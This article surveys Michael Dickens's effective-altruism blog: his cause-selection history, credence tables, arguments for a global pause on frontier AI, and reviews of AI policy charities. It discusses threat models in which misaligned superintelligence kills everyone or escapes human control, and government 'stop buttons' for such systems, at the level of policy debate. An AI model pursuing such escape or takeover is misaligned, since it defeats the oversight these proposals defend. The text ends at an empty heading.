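# Philosophical Multicore, Michael Dickens's blog on AI safety giving and pausing AI

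## The blog, and how its author came to put AI risk first

Philosophical Multicore is the personal blog of Michael Dickens, who writes mostly about how to choose charities. Dickens writes from the perspective of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to help others the most with a given amount of money or time. The blog dates back to at least September 2015, when Dickens posted a long essay on choosing a cause to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and said it was also on "my blog". The blog now includes yearly accounts of Dickens's donations, arguments for halting the development of more powerful AI, reviews of the evidence on protest, and essays on investing money meant for charity.

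Dickens publishes posts on his website and sends them out by email. Many also appear on the EA Forum or on LessWrong, a discussion site with a strong interest in AI risk, where readers dispute them in the comments. The blog's email archive lists fourteen posts for the first 22 days of November 2025, including a caffeine self-experiment and a piece on what would follow if ghosts were real. By the autumn of 2026, he was sending about one email a week.

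Dickens often follows a claim with a credence, a degree of belief stated as a percentage. If someone's 90% credences are well judged, about nine in ten of those claims will turn out to be right. The percentages are judgments, and they mainly help readers see which steps of an argument Dickens thinks are shaky.

Cause prioritization means comparing whole problem areas, such as animal welfare and AI risk, to decide which should get the next dollar. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's value. Longtermism is the view that people should give heavy weight to how their actions affect the far future. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals its makers and users did not intend, and alignment research tries to prevent it. The worry is greatest for artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. P(doom)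 is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Dickens (2025) put his at around 50% in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*.

### From animals to AI

Dickens did not initially give to AI safety. Dickens spent about 100 hours on the 2015 essay *My Cause Selection*, which began from hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasant and unpleasant experiences are what matter morally. It counted the experiences of animals and any future digital minds, and gave future beings the same moral status as present ones. On these assumptions, almost all value lies in the far future, which favors work to prevent extinction. But much of that value may belong to beings that aren't human.

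The three finalists were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did technical research on AI alignment; Animal Charity Evaluators, which assessed animal charities; and Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising group. Raising for Effective Giving came first because it brought in more money than it spent and passed some of it to both of the others. MIRI came second. Dickens worried that an AI that faithfully adopted current human values might serve humans at the expense of animals, and could even fill the universe with wild-animal suffering. This made him uneasy about MIRI and about AI safety in general, though it helped that Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, shared the concern. Dickens returned to it ten years later.

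The ranking was not very stable. In 2015 Dickens leaned weakly towards preventing global catastrophes over spreading good values. In 2016 Dickens built a spreadsheet, *A Complete Quantitative Model for Cause Selection*, into which users enter low and high estimates for each quantity. It starts from a prior, an initial expectation about how effective charities tend to be, and adjusts the estimates of each cause's effectiveness for their uncertainty. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *A Bayesian model for focus area selection*, vegan advocacy came out ahead for both direct effects and the long-term future.

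For some years afterwards, Dickens gave to groups that worked on the long-term future with a focus on animals, such as the Sentience Institute, and then to global priorities research, which studies how to compare causes. He later described the second choice as a way to avoid thinking about the question.

In November 2024 Dickens turned to AI risk. P(doom) had hardly moved. What had changed, on Dickens's own account, was the recognition that an emotional dislike of x-risk work had been overriding a conclusion already reached by argument. Present-day animal suffering seemed too vast to set aside, and people who talked about human extinction often seemed to forget every other sentient being. The main credences behind the new ranking were these:

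| Claim (November 2024) | Credence |
|---|---|
| Longtermist work focused on non-humans is important | 95% |
| That work is far more neglected than human-focused x-risk work | 99% |
| At equal funding, the next dollar does more good in x-risk work | 75% |
| The same holds at current, unequal funding | 65% |
| X-risk matters more than global priorities research | 70% |
| Engineered pandemics are considerably less likely than AI to cause extinction | 95% |
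| Nuclear war is less of an extinction risk than AI | 85% |
| AI policy is more promising than technical alignment research | 80% |

In the table, Dickens is more confident about his comparisons among risks. He is less sure about giving to x-risk over animals (65%), x-risk over research on priorities (70%), and policy over alignment research (80%). If those three judgments were independent, the chance that all of them are right would be about 36%. They surely aren't independent, and an option can be the best bet without being more likely than not to be the best. Still, his overall preference looks fairly tentative.

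### Technical research against policy

Dickens preferred policy for two reasons. Alignment research did not seem on track to succeed before very powerful AI arrived, and political support for regulation had turned out stronger than expected. For example, SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, won wide backing in 2024 before the governor vetoed it. Dickens also built a rough model of the choice.

In the model, a donation works like a vote. A vote changes an election only when it breaks a tie, so its expected value depends on how likely a tie is. Similarly, solving alignment will cost some unknown sum and the world will spend some other unknown sum on it, so an extra donation matters only if total spending would otherwise fall just short. Dickens's median guesses were $100 billion for the cost and $1 billion for the spending.

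Those guesses don't make the case for research hopeless, because nobody knows either figure to within a few billion dollars. Dickens's uncertainty is wide and fat-tailed, meaning that values many times larger or smaller than the median still have a real probability, so the two distributions overlap a good deal. If the uncertainty around each guess followed a normal distribution (the ordinary bell curve), which puts almost no probability far from the middle, the chance of a tie would be extremely small.

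In the following illustration, only the two medians come from Dickens. Suppose the guesses for cost and spending are independent and each follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where every step is a factor of ten. Each has a standard deviation of one step, and their medians lie two steps apart. The gap between cost and spending then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 steps, so spending covers the cost only when the gap is at least 2/1.41 = 1.41 standard deviations below its average, which happens about 8% of the time. If a donor is more confident in the same medians and halves both spreads on the log scale, the required deviation doubles to 2.83 standard deviations and the chance drops to about 0.2%. The chance that an extra $1 million tips the outcome also falls, from about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million.

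Using inputs that he called made up, Dickens estimated that policy was about 3 times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raise the ratio above 1,000. Research is more cost-effective if the chance of solving alignment without government intervention is close to 50/50, because ties are most likely at those odds.

The ratio can run from under 1 to over 1,000, so its central value is of little use to a donor. Dickens also said that he decided to fund policy before he built the model, and that he would have changed the model if its result had gone against that decision. He would have dropped the decision only if no reasonable inputs could support it. The model's agreement with his decision therefore shows only that the choice is consistent with some defensible set of numbers. The model is more useful for showing where the disagreement lies. The same reasoning that leads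 Dickens away from research would lead someone who thinks current alignment methods have an even chance of working to fund it. The spending guess also assumed no regulation. If policy work did slow AI down, research would have more years and more money, which would strengthen the case for funding it.

### Whether aligned AI would be good for animals

In 2024 Dickens set the animal question aside, reasoning that non-humans would probably be fine if humans managed to build friendly AI. A year later Dickens again had the worry from 2015. While Dickens was preparing a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, the group asked that it cover "AI-for-animals", work to make advanced AI good for non-humans as well as humans. Dickens at first declined, then reversed that decision because of a short argument.

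In Dickens's example, there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned to humans will be good for animals, which leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome. AI-for-animals receives far less than 20% as much money as AI safety. If cost-effectiveness falls in proportion to the money already invested, the next dollar does more good in AI-for-animals.

The argument depends heavily on the "if" in that last step, which Dickens hedged with a "maybe". It means that each doubling of a field's budget buys the same amount of progress. The argument also assumes that a doubling buys as much in one field as in the other, though nobody has shown that money spent today can shape how a superintelligence treats animals. Finally, it assumes that the two bad outcomes are about equally bad. On Dickens's utilitarian view, a future full of suffering animals might well be worse than an empty one, which would strengthen the argument.

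The 20% chance that AI is bad for animals applies only if alignment succeeds, so the argument also depends, less visibly, on the probability of misalignment. If *p* is the probability of a misalignment catastrophe and *q* is the chance that aligned AI is bad for animals, the animal problem arises with probability (1 − *p*) × *q*. It deserves the next dollar if its funding share is below that figure divided by *p*. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 20%, the threshold is 20%, which matches Dickens's figure. With *p* at 90%, it is about 2%. The argument therefore works at Dickens's own P(doom) but weakens quickly at higher estimates.

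Dickens did not donate on the basis of this argument. It compares whole fields, but donors choose particular projects, and the x-risk projects Dickens liked best were perhaps even more neglected than AI-for-animals. Groups seeking a pause in AI development would also give animal work more time if they succeeded. Both replies are reasonable, though the first relies on Dickens's impression of how neglected a few projects are, and Dickens gives no figures.

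Dickens later abandoned the 80% figure too. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Dickens (2026) explained having assumed that AI would be aligned through something like "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to give AI the values humans would hold if they knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would presumably see factory farming as wrong. Present methods instead train models to follow approved behavior or a written list of values, and Dickens saw no strong reason to expect these methods to give animals better than 50/50 odds.

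Dickens's new estimate starts from five rough scenarios. He gives a 40% chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, and 15% to each of the other four: alignment proves fairly easy, AI takes much longer than expected, humanity decides not to build superintelligence, or nothing dramatic happens. If AI takes longer or humanity holds off, he supposed, researchers would solve alignment thoroughly, with an 80% chance of a good result for animals. If alignment is easy, he put that chance at 50%. The probability that aligned ASI is good for animals is then (30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) / 45%, or 70%. This assumes that extra time always leads to a solution. If it did so only half the time, the answer would be 65%, so this generous assumption matters less than the 80% and the 50%, which are guesses.

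Others put the chance much lower. Simon, a biologist writing on the EA Forum, guesses about 30%, thinking particularly of wild animals. He reasons that AI that goes well for humans will probably have the values of an average person today, who tolerates a great deal of suffering on farms, and may lock those values in. His guess makes *q* 70%, and if P(doom) is 50%, the next dollar should go to AI-for-animals until its budget reaches 70% of AI safety's.

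In November 2026 Dickens published *An ASI that's bad for animal welfare is probably bad for humans, too*. Dickens had already given one reason for this view in the March essay: the alignment techniques more likely to hold up are also more likely to be good for animals, which makes futures that are good for everyone or bad for everyone more likely. The title's claim also follows from the March credences. AI is bad for both humans and animals in 40% of futures and bad for animals alone in 13.5% (30% × 20% plus 15% × 50%), so about three quarters of the futures that are bad for animals are also bad for humans. But this is compatible with a 30% chance that AI that serves humans is bad for animals, and Dickens uses that 30% in the funding argument.

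### Population ethics and unawareness

Much of the case for putting x-risk first depends on whether it is a loss if future people never live because humanity died out. This is a question in population ethics, which the online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines as covering the moral problems that arise when actions affect who is born, how many people are born, and how well they live. On the total view, an outcome is better if it has a greater sum of well-being, so the loss from extinction includes all the good lives that would have followed. Many person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be good only if it is good for someone. On these views, creating a happy person is neutral, so that loss mostly disappears.

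In August 2026 Dickens released an online quiz on population ethics, with 13 to 17 questions that ask users to rank imaginary populations. Dickens (2026) says in *Population ethics is a big deal* that every set of answers contradicts itself, has an implication most people would dislike, or both. These questions have practical stakes for charity. Malaria nets save children and raise the population, at least at first, while family planning lowers it. Charity evaluators usually count the years of life a net saves but ignore the lives that family planning prevents, and it is hard to find a consistent view that supports doing both.

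The first version was taken by 582 people, according to the results post Philosophical Multicore sent out in September. They avoided contradiction in different ways. One reader commented under the EA Forum post that they had no conflicts and only one unpopular implication, the "repugnant conclusion" that a huge population of lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Another also had no conflicts, but had accepted six other odd implications and preferred all six to that one. On LessWrong, a reader commenting under *Population ethics is a big deal* planned to keep ignoring the whole field, and was told that this is also a position, an extreme one on which no outcomes can be ranked.

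Michael Plant, who worked on these questions for a PhD, raised a better objection in the EA Forum comments. The quiz treats each answer as a sign of one settled theory, but a sensible person may give some weight to several. Plant leans towards a person-affecting view but gives other theories some weight, and so answered that a world with one extra miserable person is worse. The quiz then assigned Plant a theory that Plant rejects. Dickens conceded that the quiz has no room for moral uncertainty and said that adding it would create too many possible answers to be practical. That is a fair reason to leave it out, but it means that a conflict the quiz reports may only reflect the user's uncertainty between theories. A second version, with results in October, added a question another commenter had requested, on whether enough barely happy lives can outweigh terrible suffering.

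Dickens followed it in October with *The convergence argument for the total view*. It starts with a claim about how careful reflection would tend to change people's opinions if a true moral theory exists. Any such argument needs evidence that people who reflect longer do move towards the total view, and some reason to think they move because it is true rather than because of the people they associate with.

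Anthony DiGiovanni has argued in a series of essays that people who want to help everyone impartially, including those in the far future, have no non-arbitrary reason to prefer any action over another, because their actions have many consequences that have never occurred to them. DiGiovanni calls this unawareness. *Why intuitive comparisons of large-scale impact are unjustified* represents a strategy's expected value under unawareness as an interval instead of a single number, so nobody can say which strategy is better when the intervals are too wide. If DiGiovanni is right, the table of 2024 credences gives no guidance. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Toby Tremlett and Will Aldred, 2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for replies and comments, and Dickens submitted an entry that August.

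Dickens's main reply is that the problem proves too much, since nobody can list every way a sandwich might kill them, yet people still eat sandwiches. DiGiovanni answers that people understand sandwiches and have a long record of eating them safely. Dickens responds that the unknown lies outside the model in both cases, and that long-range forecasting is a harder version of what geopolitical forecasters already do with some success. People can also have good reasons they can't yet state, as mathematicians do when they correctly sense that a conjecture is true years before anyone proves it. These points make it hard to draw a sharp line between everyday decisions and decisions about the far future. But they don't show that anyone forecasts the far future better than chance, and mathematicians at least find out eventually whether they were right.

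Dickens also holds that unknown effects cancel out in expectation, so decisions can be based on the known ones. One of the competition's judges objected with an example in which there are strong but conflicting reasons to think each of two piles of pebbles is heavier, and a faint breeze then carries a little dust from one pile to the other. If the strong reasons really cancel out, the dust should decide which pile to bet on, and the judge doubted that it should. Dickens's choice of AI policy over animals and alignment research depends on this principle, because it rests on credences of 65% to 80% about effects that no one has yet observed.

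## The case for pausing frontier AI

The policy that Dickens most wants is a pause, meaning a halt to developing AI more capable than today's. Dickens would like it to take the form of a global ban on building superintelligence until someone has proved it safe. The argument has a few steps:

1. Researchers probably won't solve alignment before superintelligent AI arrives.
2. Nobody knows how to write milder safety rules that would prevent extinction.
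3. Delaying AI costs little compared with extinction.
4. So the least bad plan is a global ban until developers can show that superintelligence is safe.

On the first step, Dickens (2024) noted in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* that experts disagree about whether refinements of current methods will be enough. He thought the field probably needs fundamentally new ones (70%). Humanity might still survive if alignment proves easy or superintelligence proves hard to build, but a donor can't make either of those more likely. For the case that failure would be fatal, Dickens refers readers to MIRI's introduction, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that these will very likely be the wrong ones.

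Some people who build AI now accept part of this. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believes no lab has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". His claim is weaker than Dickens's because it leaves open that researchers may still solve the problem in time.

The second step is true, but it supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because nobody knows how to write a lasting global ban either. Dickens still has to show that a ban is more likely to work than milder rules, even after allowing for the chance that governments never agree to one.

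### "There is no good plan"

In November 2025 Dickens agreed with critics who call a pause infeasible, writing, "I don't think it's going to work." He didn't expect milder regulation or alignment research to work either. He put P(doom) at around 50% and thought that if humanity survived, it would be through luck. He called a global ban a bad plan that was "less bad than anything else I've heard", and said he had no strong argument for ranking it first. He argued mainly that the other plans are worse than people think, but also that a pause is less hopeless than they think.

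He also admitted that nobody, himself included, had done a good job of explaining why a pause is still the best move for someone whose P(doom) is below 95%. This is a serious gap, because a botched pause can add at most 5 percentage points to a 95% risk but up to 50 points to a 50% risk. Someone at 50% therefore needs to show that a pause would lower the risk on balance, not just that the risk is high.

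Many people who worry about AI put the chance of extinction far below 95%. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Dickens would most need to persuade people like these, and the argument that would persuade them is the one he says is missing.

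Dickens still supports weaker regulation. He allows that he may be wrong about it, and he thinks some of it would be fairly easy to pass and would make a ban easier to achieve later. Whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting would expose dangerous behavior at AI companies, which could raise concern later. Governments that monitor computing power can shut systems down more easily. Export restrictions on GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, would make it easier to regulate how people use them. The US, China and the EU would probably agree on a treaty more easily if each had its own rules. Export restrictions fit this plan least well because they may antagonize China, and a global ban needs China's consent.

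### China and less careful companies

Dickens thought the strongest objection to a pause was that China or a less careful company might get to superintelligence first if careful developers stopped, but he was 90% confident that this objection was wrong. He said that China was behind the US and seemed less interested in a race, and that treaties had worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. He also said that the companies that had done the most to speed up AI had all done so in the name of safety.

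Dickens also argued that it rarely matters who builds superintelligence first, because if alignment is hard, everyone dies whoever builds it, and if the AI is fully aligned, it will refuse to help its makers take over the world. But an AI that is aligned only in the sense of doing what its makers intend, with no ethics of its own, wouldn't refuse. By 2025 Dickens was listing misuse and malevolent actors among the dangers that remain after alignment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the builder rarely matters.

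The US still led China in late 2026, but perhaps not by enough to allow a long pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that November that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), a reply by Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would have the US pause at once to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. So the 2024 point that China is behind supports a short American pause, but a long one needs China's agreement.

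The other half of the objection, about careless companies, has changed more. Axios reported in September 2026 that people at the leading labs were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said he was quitting over the race with OpenAI. Such people are asking for a rule that binds every company, so the fear of being overtaken is a much stronger argument against one company stopping alone than against a ban.

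A ban would still need a way to catch cheating. In *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, Justin Weinberg (2026) describes a proposal from a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and governments would gradually retire most or all of the existing ones. The replacement chips would run approved models efficiently but be of no practical use for training new ones, even if stolen. The group concludes that a pause of at least ten years is feasible, provided that world leaders would want to pause if they could trust each other or detect cheating in time. The proposal addresses the worry about cheating well, but it leaves open how leaders would come to want a pause.

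### What researchers could do during a pause

AI companies often say that they need the most advanced models to learn how to align them. Dickens called this disingenuous, or at least motivated reasoning, because Anthropic was pushing the frontier forward, not just matching it. He was 90% confident that a company could do nearly as well with models three quarters as good as the best, and 98% confident that it could meet its stated goal by arranging to study other companies' models, if they would agree. He was 60% confident that by having the best models, people learn as much about making AI stronger as about making it safe.

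Those replies show that no single company has to lead, but they don't address a pause in which nobody gets a better model. In the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, Nora Belrose predicted that such a pause would stall alignment research in a "winter" and that plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy, with no new evidence to refute them. The objection was stronger in 2023, because a pause now would leave researchers with far more capable models than they had then, and Dickens is right that nobody has fully aligned even existing models. But some failures may appear only in stronger systems, so Belrose's concern becomes more serious the longer a pause lasts.

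A related concern is hardware overhang, a stock of computing power so large that developers could make AI much more capable just by using more of it. If training pauses while factories keep making chips, capabilities could leap when it resumes. Dickens replied that a pause would reduce demand for chips, and cited a report in which the research group AI Impacts looked for similar leaps in other industries and found none that matched what people fear. He also accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of bad faith for raising the issue while trying to fund more hardware (95%). Altman's motives don't affect whether the leap would happen, and lower demand would only slow the build-up. The better answer is to design the pause around hardware. Dickens thought that both sides should see slower chip progress as good or at least neutral (75%), and the hardwired pause would shrink the stock of training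 chips directly.

### Lost benefits

One objection to a pause is that people who die during it would miss the benefits of a superintelligence that went well, which might cure diseases and make everyone rich. Dickens replied that this objection matters only if P(doom) is below about 0.1% or if future generations count for very little. Bringing AI sooner helps people alive now, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from living.

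Suppose that future generations count for nothing, as some of the person-affecting views in the last section imply. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75% (these figures and the estimates below are not Dickens's). If aligned superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, then a ten-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 7.5% of people now alive. The pause would still be worth it for people now alive if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points, for example from 50% to below 42.5%. So at Dickens's P(doom), his conclusion can hold without longtermism, but only if the pause makes AI a good deal safer. At a P(doom) of 5%, a ten-year pause can't be worth it on these terms.

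### Enforcement and freedom

Belrose also feared that enforcing a worldwide pause could lead to tyranny. Dickens was 95% confident that slowing AI doesn't require authoritarian government. Rules on AI chips as strict as the American ones on pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that criminals turn into methamphetamine, would be enough to slow and monitor hardware, and only a few companies make the chips. Even if governments had to collect GPUs from individuals, Dickens pointed out, Australia had made its citizens hand over their guns. (The Australian law covered certain types of gun, mainly semi-automatic rifles and some shotguns.)

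The comparison with medicine holds as long as training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialized chips. If better methods let a small group train one on ordinary hardware, governments would have to watch far more people far more closely. Dickens later gave this possibility as a reason to pause early.

### Dangers that remain after alignment

Between 2024 and 2025, Dickens became somewhat more confident in a pause, largely because of what he calls non-alignment problems. He lists misuse, harm to animals, the welfare of AI systems themselves, conflicts that cause suffering on a vast scale, gradual loss of human power, malevolent people in control, and moral error. Solving alignment would not solve any of these, and each might need its own solution. A pause would give people more time to work on them all, though Dickens believed only weakly that it was the best way to handle them.

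A pause would also ease a dilemma that Dickens had described a year earlier. People can't fully align AI until they solve some foundational problems in ethics, but without aligned AI they will go extinct before solving them. With more time, they could at least try to solve the ethics first.

This is probably the best reason for someone with a moderate P(doom) to favor a pause, because it includes risks that a P(doom) based on misalignment leaves out. But a ban on new frontier models would leave today's models running, and people could still misuse them or hand decisions over to them. A ban that ends when AI is "proven safe" will also end too soon for animals or digital minds if the people applying the test only ask whether the AI obeys humans. Dickens would need a much broader test of safety, which would be harder to pass.

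### Pausing now or at human level

Some people support a pause but want to wait until AI reaches human level, when it could help with safety research. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) describes a version of this as a fallback if a global pause isn't achievable. Safety-minded companies would stop at the last possible moment and use whatever lead they had to do alignment research with the help of nearly superintelligent AI.

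Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, defines human-level AI as AI that does most jobs at least as well as skilled humans, and gives four reasons not to wait for it:

- Human-level AI will be so valuable that companies and their lobbyists will fight hard to continue.
- AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and will probably be better at the latter because progress there is easier to measure. If one person in a garage can do what once took a team of PhDs, secret research becomes harder to catch.
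- A company that plans to stop at the last minute will have to choose between a certain loss of profit and an uncertain risk of killing everyone. Dickens doesn't expect anyone to judge that risk rationally under so much pressure.
- Cheap labor that people can copy without limit may change society so much that plans made beforehand no longer work.

The point about secret research seems the strongest to me in one respect only: it applies even if every government sincerely wants the pause.

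 The lobbying and the pressure on executives would matter less if governments were determined.

But Dickens argues that the public already dislikes AI, and that if it starts taking people's jobs, their anger could create enough political will to outweigh the money. He hopes the anger will be enough, but sees no reason to delay trying for a pause. If that anger is the most likely route to a pause, though, a pause may realistically come closer to human-level AI than Dickens would like.

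In 2024 Dickens thought transformative AI was unlikely but possible within five years, and cited Amodei's view that human-level AI could arrive in one or two. He therefore preferred quick, crude regulation to careful drafting. By July 2026 he was warning that "ASAP" might mean "at human-level AI" by the time politicians were ready to act.

### Lifting a pause

Critics used to worry mainly that a pause would never end. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that developers might not be able to meet a demanding safety standard for decades, or perhaps centuries. Meanwhile the hardware overhang would grow, and society might keep extending the pause because it foresaw a sudden jump in capabilities. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, expects that investors would leave and momentum would be very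 hard to rebuild, so a pause now could mean superintelligence never comes.

Dickens called permanent regulation a real concern but thought the tradeoff was worth it. He doubted that people who knew how to build friendly AI would keep forbidding it for, say, a thousand years. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, agrees that the risk of never restarting is low, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. That seems right over centuries, but it is less reassuring to someone who hopes to benefit in their lifetime.

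Dickens raised the opposite worry in the title of a September 2026 blog post, which predicts that people will probably lift a pause too soon and that nobody will survive. The post opens with a "simplified mental model" that he had held until a few months before, in which one possibility was that AI developers race ahead with fatal results. In 2025 he had doubted that the world would manage to pause at all, but the new title implies that even a successful pause would probably end in disaster.

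Even if that is true, a pause can still be the best option. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of extinction is 50% without a pause and 10% after one that lasts long enough. If there is an 80% chance that governments lift the pause too early, and the risk then returns to 50%, the overall risk is 20% × 10% + 80% × 50%, or 42%. That is a reduction of 8 points, slightly more than the 7.5 points needed to offset the harm of a ten-year delay to people now alive. But if a hardware overhang makes an early restart more dangerous than no pause, with a risk of 60%, the overall risk is 50%, the same as without a pause. The jump in capabilities that Barnett describes therefore weakens Dickens's case more if the pause is likely to end early.

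The outcome of a pause depends largely on who decides that AI is safe, and how. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to judge how risky it is. A ban restrains development, but governments must also judge the risk well to know when to lift it. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Mitigating pause failures*, would wait for a broad consensus that people know how to develop frontier AI safely. That standard would lead to Barnett's endless pause if "consensus" is read strictly, or to the early restart that Dickens fears if it is read loosely.

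### Anthropic's delay

In 2024, Dickens proposed a similar rule for individual companies. Under this rule, a company that really needs frontier models for safety research should stop development, learn everything it can about alignment from its current model, and publish a report on how it would use a stronger one to improve alignment. Outside alignment researchers should then review the report, and the company should resume development only if the reviewers strongly agree that the report is reasonable.

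On November 30, 2026, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. The delay partly resembles the first two of Dickens's steps, since it holds back a stronger model while staff work on safety. But Anthropic hasn't stopped development, because smaller-scale research continues. Amodei also gave a date for the delay, whereas Dickens wanted its end to depend on a verdict from outside reviewers. Amodei does want the law to require more outside scrutiny. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through his principles for legislation, which include audits and embedded evaluators with access like an employee's.

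The delay is also very small next to what Dickens wants, and next to the many years of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary.

A company could go further without permanently leaving the race. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading lab stop frontier training, move its staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if its rivals don't follow. This would limit the company's losses if nobody joins it, and those losses are the main objection to stopping alone. It would also drop Dickens's last condition, because the lab could resume when its rivals kept going, even if nobody thought its plan was safe.

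## Choosing AI charities, and the evidence on protests and letters

An individual donor who wants AI paused can pay people to campaign for it. In 2024 Dickens looked for a grantmaker to choose those people for him and found none he trusted. Most of the grantmakers funded technical research. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, did recommend seven AI policy groups, but they included the three that Dickens ended up liking least. So he reviewed the groups himself.

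### How Dickens reviewed the groups

Dickens listed every AI policy group he could find and reviewed 28 of them, spending one or two hours on each. He stopped reviewing a group as soon as he found a reason not to give to it, so some reviews leave out obvious information. This method is sensible for someone who only needs a few good options, but it makes the reviews less useful to a reader who wants to know how good the rejected groups are, since Dickens may never have seen their best work.

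Dickens wanted groups to be open about the risk of extinction and to propose something concrete enough for a government to enact. He also preferred advocacy to policy research. He was 90% confident that advocacy was more neglected, and 70% confident that moving from no regulation to mediocre regulation matters more than moving from mediocre to good. He was only 50% confident that a law to slow AI is easy to write, which, if true, would make further research unnecessary.

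His rule about large funders was more controversial. Dickens was 80% confident that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had given $105 million to one of the 28 groups, had bad judgment on AI policy. As a rule of thumb, he didn't want to fund anything it had funded. Neel Nanda objected in the comments that a funder's mistakes don't make everything it supports bad. Dickens replied that he treated its funding as weak to moderate evidence against a group, and that it stopped mattering once he had looked at what the group did. Alex Lawsen, who had investigated the grant, then pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended money for Palisade Research, one of Dickens's top five, which the rule would have excluded if applied strictly.

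Dickens also distrusted groups that try to build influence now to use later. His evidence came mostly from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave the company $30 million for a seat on its board. The board later fired Sam Altman, but he came back and the safety-minded members left. Scott Alexander replied that Dickens had counted only the failures, and gave the example of Abraham Lincoln, who gained power inside a government that enforced slavery and then abolished it. Dickens said the reply had made him less certain.

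Alexander also worried about losing the goodwill of AI companies, whose executives may one day decide how much of their AI to assign to alignment research. Dickens answered that their goodwill matters only if alignment is fairly easy, progress is slow enough, and the executives are open to persuasion. Alexander's point about Lincoln doesn't seem to have changed Dickens's giving much. A year later, Dickens was increasingly wary of people in AI safety and thought a large minority of them were predictably making things worse.

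Dickens says he could be substantially wrong about many of the groups. He had friends at Palisade and at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and he says he might have ranked Palisade third instead of fourth if he hadn't been trying not to favor his friends. He also published the reviews without showing them to the groups, because he thought contacting all 28 would take a long time and might make him too polite to include accurate criticisms.

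Readers soon found two errors. MIRI did work with policymakers, and the Centre for the Governance of AI did far more policy research than technical research. Dickens corrected the MIRI entry but kept MIRI in fifth place, and considered the other error irrelevant to his decision. Giving the charities a few days' notice would probably have caught both mistakes. Larks, a commenter who used to write similar reviews, said that a spreadsheet and a template email had kept such checks manageable.

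Even donors who ask questions may not get good answers. In March 2026, in *MichaelDickens's Quick takes*, a thread of short notes, Dickens described trying to give away $20,000 in 2015. Some charities never replied, and many sent shallow answers. A few months later he took a philanthropy class at Stanford in which each group of students had a $20,000 grant to award, and charities went out of their way to help. Some of the charities that didn't reply to him in later years may therefore have been treating him as they usually treat small donors.

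### The Center for AI Policy and the Horizon Institute

Dickens's criteria led him to very different views of two groups in Washington. One, the Center for AI Policy, wanted the US government to have a "stop button" for AI. Under its model law, buyers of $30,000 AI chips would fill in a one-page form, developers of the most advanced systems would need permits that depended on the quality of their safety testing, and the government could shut down a system that was escaping human control. The group was willing to criticize Altman in public, and it was well short of its $1.6 million budget for 2025. Dickens ranked it third, but it was not among the contenders he discussed a year later.

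The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in government offices and think tanks. Dickens reviewed six pieces of fellows' work that Horizon had highlighted and that seemed relevant to AI. He judged three of them perhaps marginally useful against existential risk, one irrelevant and two probably harmful. One of the six was an article arguing that people shouldn't worry about existential risk at all. He was 55% confident that the world would be better off without Horizon.

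A credence of 55% is close to even odds, and six publications are weak evidence about an organization that mainly places people in jobs. A commenter who knew some of the people involved thought the review was a little harsh. Another, Abby Babby, said that policy groups do a lot of work they can't discuss in public.

Dickens answered that if a group's public work is poor, he has no reason to think its private work is better. This is a fair rule for a donor with no inside information. But it favors groups that protest or draft model laws, whose work is public by nature, over groups that work through private meetings, regardless of which do more.

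### Where the money went

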